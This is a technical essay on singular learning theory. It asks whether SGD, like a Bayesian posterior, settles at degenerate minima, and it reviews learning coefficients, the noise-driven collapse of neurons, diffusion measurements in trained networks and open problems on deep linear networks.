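Without label noise, the gradient noise in these networks vanishes at every global minimum. When the labels are noisy, it vanishes completely only where the Jacobian is zero, meaning that a small change to any single weight has no first-order effect on the output. A network with at least two layers meets this condition when all its weights are zero, but the condition is hard to meet for a trained network that makes useful predictions. SGD should therefore stop completely, as it does in the fourth landscape, much less often than it moves slowly along some directions.

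### A tie in the learning coefficient

Corlouer and Macé present the fourth landscape as a case where the posterior concentrates at the origin and SGD does not. They write that the origin has a "higher" local learning coefficient than the rest of the line, although by their definition a more degenerate point has a lower one. In fact, the coefficients are equal.

On the line away from the origin, the loss is quartic in w₁ and constant along w₂, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. At the origin, the loss in polar coordinates is r⁸ cos⁴ θ. The radius r gives the ratio (1 + 1)/8 = 1/4, and the angle θ gives 1/4 where cos θ = 0. The smaller ratio is λ, which is again 1/4, but m = 2 because both coordinates attain it.

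The larger multiplicity breaks the tie in favour of the origin, but only by a logarithmic factor, as in the cross-shaped test case. Along the line, the posterior density rises in proportion to 1/|w₂| towards the origin and levels off at a distance of order n^(−1/8). The share of the posterior farther than any fixed distance from the origin therefore falls only as 1/log n, compared with n^(−1/6) in the second landscape.

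Suppose the prior is flat and confines w₂ to the interval from −1 to 1. Half the posterior then lies within 0.1 of w₂ = 0 after about a million observations in the second landscape, and after about twenty trillion in the fourth.

The runs in the post used 5,000 batches of 20, or 100,000 examples. With that much data and the same prior, the posterior in the fourth landscape places about 18% of its weight within 0.1 of w₂ = 0, compared with 10% for a uniform distribution. If SGD runs start uniformly on the line, the share in that region stays at 10% however long they train. SGD therefore differs from the posterior, but an ideal Bayesian learner would also still be spread along most of the line.

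SGD stays where it is on the fourth landscape's line of minima because its own noise is zero there, not because the Bayesian preference is weak. Larsson analysed isotropic noise on losses of the form w₁^(2k)w₂^(2k), which have the same kind of tie where the two axes cross. In a heuristic calculation in the limit of weak noise, the process moved along an axis until it reached the crossing, where it became trapped. Near its line of minima, the fourth landscape has the same form with k = 2, so isotropic noise should carry a process to the origin there too.

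## What later theory and larger networks show

The four landscapes in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* have one or two parameters, while a large neural network has billions. Corlouer and Macé list this first among the limits of their work. Their data are also independent Gaussian numbers, and their models are linear in the input, whereas most networks apply nonlinear functions to it. Developers do not usually train large language models to convergence, and the critical points of these models tend to be saddles, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Corlouer and Macé thought it plausible that their observations would generalize, but did not know exactly when noise follows curvature in realistic models.

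### Noise that attracts

A comment under *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* pointed to an earlier paper, *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023). *Stochastic Collapse* showed that noise that vanishes at a point can pull SGD towards that point as well as hold it there.

Later work studied invariant sets, regions of parameter space that SGD cannot leave once it has entered, whatever the batches or the learning rate. Neural networks have many of them. Suppose a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero. Every batch gradient for those parameters is zero, so they stay at zero. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every batch gives them the same update, so they stay identical. In either case, a smaller network could compute the same function. In the post's models, every point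 where ∇Q = 0 is an invariant set.

Chen and colleagues derived a condition for attraction by treating SGD as continuous motion. In one dimension, let δ be the distance from an invariant point, h the curvature of the loss there, and cδ² the variance of the noise per unit of training time. The point attracts SGD if

h + c/2 > 0,

and does not if the sum is negative. The noise term is positive because random percentage changes shrink a quantity on balance: a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of it. Strong noise can even outweigh negative curvature, so SGD may settle on a saddle or a local maximum. At the tops of the post's barriers, however, the curvature is far too negative for this. In the first landscape it outweighs the noise term by a factor of about 40 at the settings of the main run.

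For Q = δ² the curvature at the minimum is zero, so any label noise makes the minimum attractive. Each step multiplies δ by 1 − 2ηs, and close to the minimum the average logarithm of this factor is approximately

−2ηδ² − 2η²/B.

The first term comes from the gradient and the second from the noise. They are equal at δ = √(η/B), which is about 0.022 at the post's settings. Below that distance, noise pulls a typical run inward faster than the gradient does. Moving from δ = 0.01 to δ = 0.005 takes about 63,000 steps with noise and 750,000 without it.

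This attraction is compatible with stickiness because the steps shrink in proportion to δ even as they move the run inward. The attraction is also not specifically towards the most degenerate point. In the fourth landscape, it speeds a run towards the nearby line of minima rather than the origin.

Chen and colleagues also analysed a single neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight. They proved that label noise draws both weights to zero if the noise is strong enough relative to the correlation between inputs and targets. The cross-shaped test case is a neuron of this kind with a linear activation and no correlation, so any amount of label noise draws its weights to the centre of the cross.

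Chen and colleagues then looked for collapse in two image classifiers. They trained VGG-16 for 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18 for a million steps on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Several layers developed large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. To count the independent neurons in a layer, they discarded neurons with weights below 10% of the layer's largest norm and merged those that differed by no more than 10% of their norms. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons.

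Another experiment varied when the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but runs that stayed longer at the higher rate had fewer independent neurons and were more accurate after the cut.

The clusters are good evidence that SGD approaches these invariant sets in real networks, but the evidence that gradient noise is the cause is weaker. In the theory, c is proportional to η/B, so reducing the batch size should have the same effect as raising the learning rate. Chen and colleagues found instead that changing the batch size had complicated effects. Removing or merging neurons tends to make a network more degenerate, but the condition for attraction depends on curvature and noise and does not include λ.

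### Movement caused by symmetry

Noise also moves SGD along degenerate directions in cases other than the second landscape. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that this happens systematically for a broad class of symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the loss unchanged.

For example, if a model predicts w₁w₂x and the true slope is 1, the minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. SGD can move along this curve by multiplying one weight and dividing the other by the same number. As in the cross-shaped case, each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²s², so label noise moves SGD towards the point where the two weights are equal. At the post's settings, w₁² − w₂² halves about every 140,000 steps.

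Every point on this curve has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so SGD ends at a point no more singular than where it started. As in the second landscape, SGD drifts to where the curvature across the minima is smallest.

### A limit for isotropic noise

Isotropic noise is much more closely connected to λ. Larsson divides the set of zero-loss parameters into pieces on which λ and m are constant, and derives a candidate description of how Langevin dynamics moves among them when the learning rate is very small. In this description, the process wanders within one piece until it reaches a more singular one, then wanders within that. It ends in the most singular piece it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set.

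Larsson's worked example can be applied to the two valleys in the post. If the loss near the line w₁ = 0 behaves like w₂^(2a)w₁^(2b), the distance |w₂| from the origin should follow a Bessel process of dimension 1 − a/b. For a positive whole number n, a Bessel process of dimension n describes the distance from the origin of a particle diffusing in n dimensions. The equation still makes sense for a dimension of zero or below, where the inward pull is strong enough to bring the process to the origin and keep it there.

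The dimension is −1 in the second landscape, where a = 2 and b = 1, and 0 in the fourth, where a = b = 2, so the process reaches the origin in both. According to standard formulas for Bessel processes, half the runs arrive by the time free diffusion would typically have covered 0.65 of their starting distance in the second landscape and 0.85 in the fourth. SGD, by contrast, takes ever longer to halve its distance in the second landscape and does not move along the line in the fourth.

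The minima of the first and third landscapes are isolated points. A process confined to zero loss cannot move between them, so in the candidate limit it stays at the minimum where it starts. Even with isotropic noise, the theory doesn't predict that the process always reaches the minimum with the lowest λ.

Larsson has not proved that Langevin dynamics converges to this limit. The theory also requires the loss to be real-analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series), which rules out some common activation functions. It does not cover noise shaped like the Hessian, which Larsson describes as a case of particular interest. The fourth landscape makes it hard to extend the theory simply, because such noise is zero all along its line of minima. Larsson suggests that the result may help explain why stochastic gradient methods find singular solutions that generalize well. That explanation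 fits SGD with added isotropic noise much better than it fits plain SGD.

### Slow diffusion in trained networks

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (ICLR 2026) measured how far the weights of trained networks travel from their starting point. In ordinary diffusion, this distance grows as t^(1/2), where t is the number of steps. They fitted the more general law t^α. An exponent below 1/2 means that the weights spread more slowly than in ordinary diffusion.

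| Model | Estimated λ | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M (language) | 32 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M (language) | 76.1 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories-33M (language) | 39.3 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 (vision) | 72.05 | 0.004 |
| ResNet34 (vision) | 73.5 | 0.004 |
| VGG16 (vision) | 159.7 | 0.001 |

For the language models, they continued training networks that had already converged, using the original data. For the vision models, they used an adaptive optimizer first and then SGD with a low learning rate. Training ten times as long would multiply the distance by 3.2 in ordinary diffusion, by about 2.1 for TinyStories-1M, and by about 1.01 for ResNet18. TinyStories-33M is barely slower than ordinary diffusion.

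The power law's close fit to these measurements does not show that degeneracy causes the slowness. In the theory, α equals d/(2λ), where d is the spectral dimension, a measure of how much of the available volume SGD can reach. Hennick and De Baerdemacker did not measure d separately. They calculated it from the fitted α and the estimated λ, so the formula holds automatically. Their theory also predicts that d is at most λ, which in this calculation only means that α is at most 1/2. A model that fits all its training labels could also slow down because its gradient noise disappears as its errors do. Their networks for handwritten digits provide more direct evidence, since the average learning coefficient in these networks correlated strongly with the total distance travelled.

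One of their theorems seems to support stickiness directly. It gives the time to pass through a small region around a degenerate point as proportional to ε^λ, where ε is a small error tolerance, so a lower λ means a longer passage. But the proof assumes that diffusion is equally strong in all degenerate directions, and at the minima in the post's models, the noise in those directions is zero. The theorem therefore describes a process that takes a long time to explore a large volume, whereas SGD in the post slows down because its steps shrink.

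Hennick and De Baerdemacker also compared SGD with a Bayesian posterior directly. They trained many identical small networks on a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents. They approximated the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to SGD. They then clustered the solutions and compared the share of each method's solutions in each cluster.

SGD's solutions tended to have low learning coefficients, but SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After tempering, the two distributions almost matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (it is zero for identical distributions).

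Tempering depends on a length scale, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose by testing how well different values made the theoretical SGD distribution match the observed one. The close agreement therefore shows that a one-parameter correction can reconcile SGD with the sampled posterior on this dataset. It would have been stronger evidence if they had fixed the scale in advance or reused it successfully on another problem. They also assume that SGD approaches a steady state, but acknowledge that label noise might keep probability flowing between states indefinitely.

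### Noise while a network is still learning

The post is also limited by its focus on behaviour near minima, which Corlouer's later work addresses. Corlouer and colleagues studied deep linear networks that learn to reproduce a target matrix. This matrix can be split into independent components called modes, each with a strength s. From small initial weights, gradient descent learns the modes in order of strength, starting with the strongest. Between modes, the network stays near a saddle and the loss is almost constant.

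Let a be the strength of a mode that the network has learned so far, N the number of layers and σ² the variance of the label noise. Corlouer and colleagues assumed that the layers stay balanced in size and aligned with the target's modes. They then found that the noise variance for that mode, per unit of training time, is

(η/B) N² (2(s − a)² + σ²) a^(4(N−1)/N).

The last factor reflects how strongly small changes in the weights affect the mode. It is tiny at the start of training, when a is close to zero. The term (s − a)² is the remaining error, which disappears once the network has learned the mode. Without label noise, the variance is therefore low at the start and end of training and peaks in between. Maximizing the formula puts the peak at a = s/2 for two layers and a = 3s/5 for four. Too much label noise removes the peak. In a two-layer network, the peak exists only if σ is at most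 half of s.

The predicted peaks appeared in experiments where the assumptions of balance and alignment held only approximately. A noise level that rises and then falls could therefore indicate that a network is about to finish learning a feature.

The noise did not change which features the network learned or the order in which it learned them. In a six-layer network with five modes, both gradient descent and SGD learned the modes from strongest to weakest, but SGD took longer. The continuous-time model predicts this order correctly but not the speed. In one comparison, ordinary SGD needed about 200 units of training time to learn every mode, while a simulation of the model needed about 30.

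Corlouer and colleagues also calculated where training ends. Without label noise, each learned strength converges to its target, as it does under gradient descent. With label noise, each strength has an approximately Gaussian distribution centered near its target. SGD experiments on the strongest mode agreed with both predictions, although Corlouer and colleagues suspect that the distribution with label noise would also eventually shrink to a point.

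These distributions describe the matrix the network computes. Many settings of the weights produce the same matrix, and λ can differ among them. Assuming balanced layers largely removes this choice, so these results can't be used to determine whether SGD tends toward the more degenerate settings.

Corlouer and colleagues restate the 2024 claim more cautiously than the post did. They write that SGD slows down along degenerate directions and, unlike a Bayesian learner, "can get stuck" along one. They also describe how noise disappears from a mode once it is fully learned, which they consider compatible with the earlier finding. This is weak support, because without label noise, the noise in SGD disappears at every global minimum, however degenerate.

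### The open question in 2026

The argument for stickiness extends beyond polynomial models. A network's loss depends on its parameters only through the function the network computes, so by the chain rule, the loss on every batch has zero gradient along any direction that does not change this function to first order. Degeneracy could therefore influence SGD by weakening its gradients, while it influences Bayesian learning by increasing the volume of good parameters. The two effects may favour the same solutions in many networks, but they conflict in the third and fourth landscapes.

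In *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, Levine (2026) calls it a central open question whether the geometry of singular learning theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The answer matters for safety because two networks with the same training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Levine proposes starting with deep linear networks, where researchers can calculate both the training dynamics and the geometry.

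As a deep linear network learns its modes, its loss falls in steps as it moves from one saddle to the next. In the resulting problem, called "Opposing staircases", Levine asks whether some version of the learning coefficient rises at each step. An answer could matter beyond linear networks, because *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) reports similar stages in several other architectures, including convolutional networks and a simplified form of attention. During a plateau, each network computes a function that a smaller network could express.

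The ordinary local learning coefficient does not work at a saddle, because the loss falls in some directions and the volume of parameters with lower loss does not shrink to zero. Levine's candidate replacement measures the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and uses the exponent with which this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero.

In the smallest example, that candidate falls as the network learns its only mode. Take a two-layer network with one weight per layer and loss ½(s − w₁w₂)², where s is positive. Near the saddle at the origin, the loss differs from its value there by about −sw₁w₂. The volume of nearby points whose loss is within ε of the saddle's is proportional to ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minima, where w₁w₂ = s, the exponent is 1/2. In larger networks, the exponent cannot exceed 1 at any saddle, because the points with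 exactly the saddle's loss include a surface with only one dimension fewer than the parameter space. If the staircase does rise with each mode, showing it will require a different measure.
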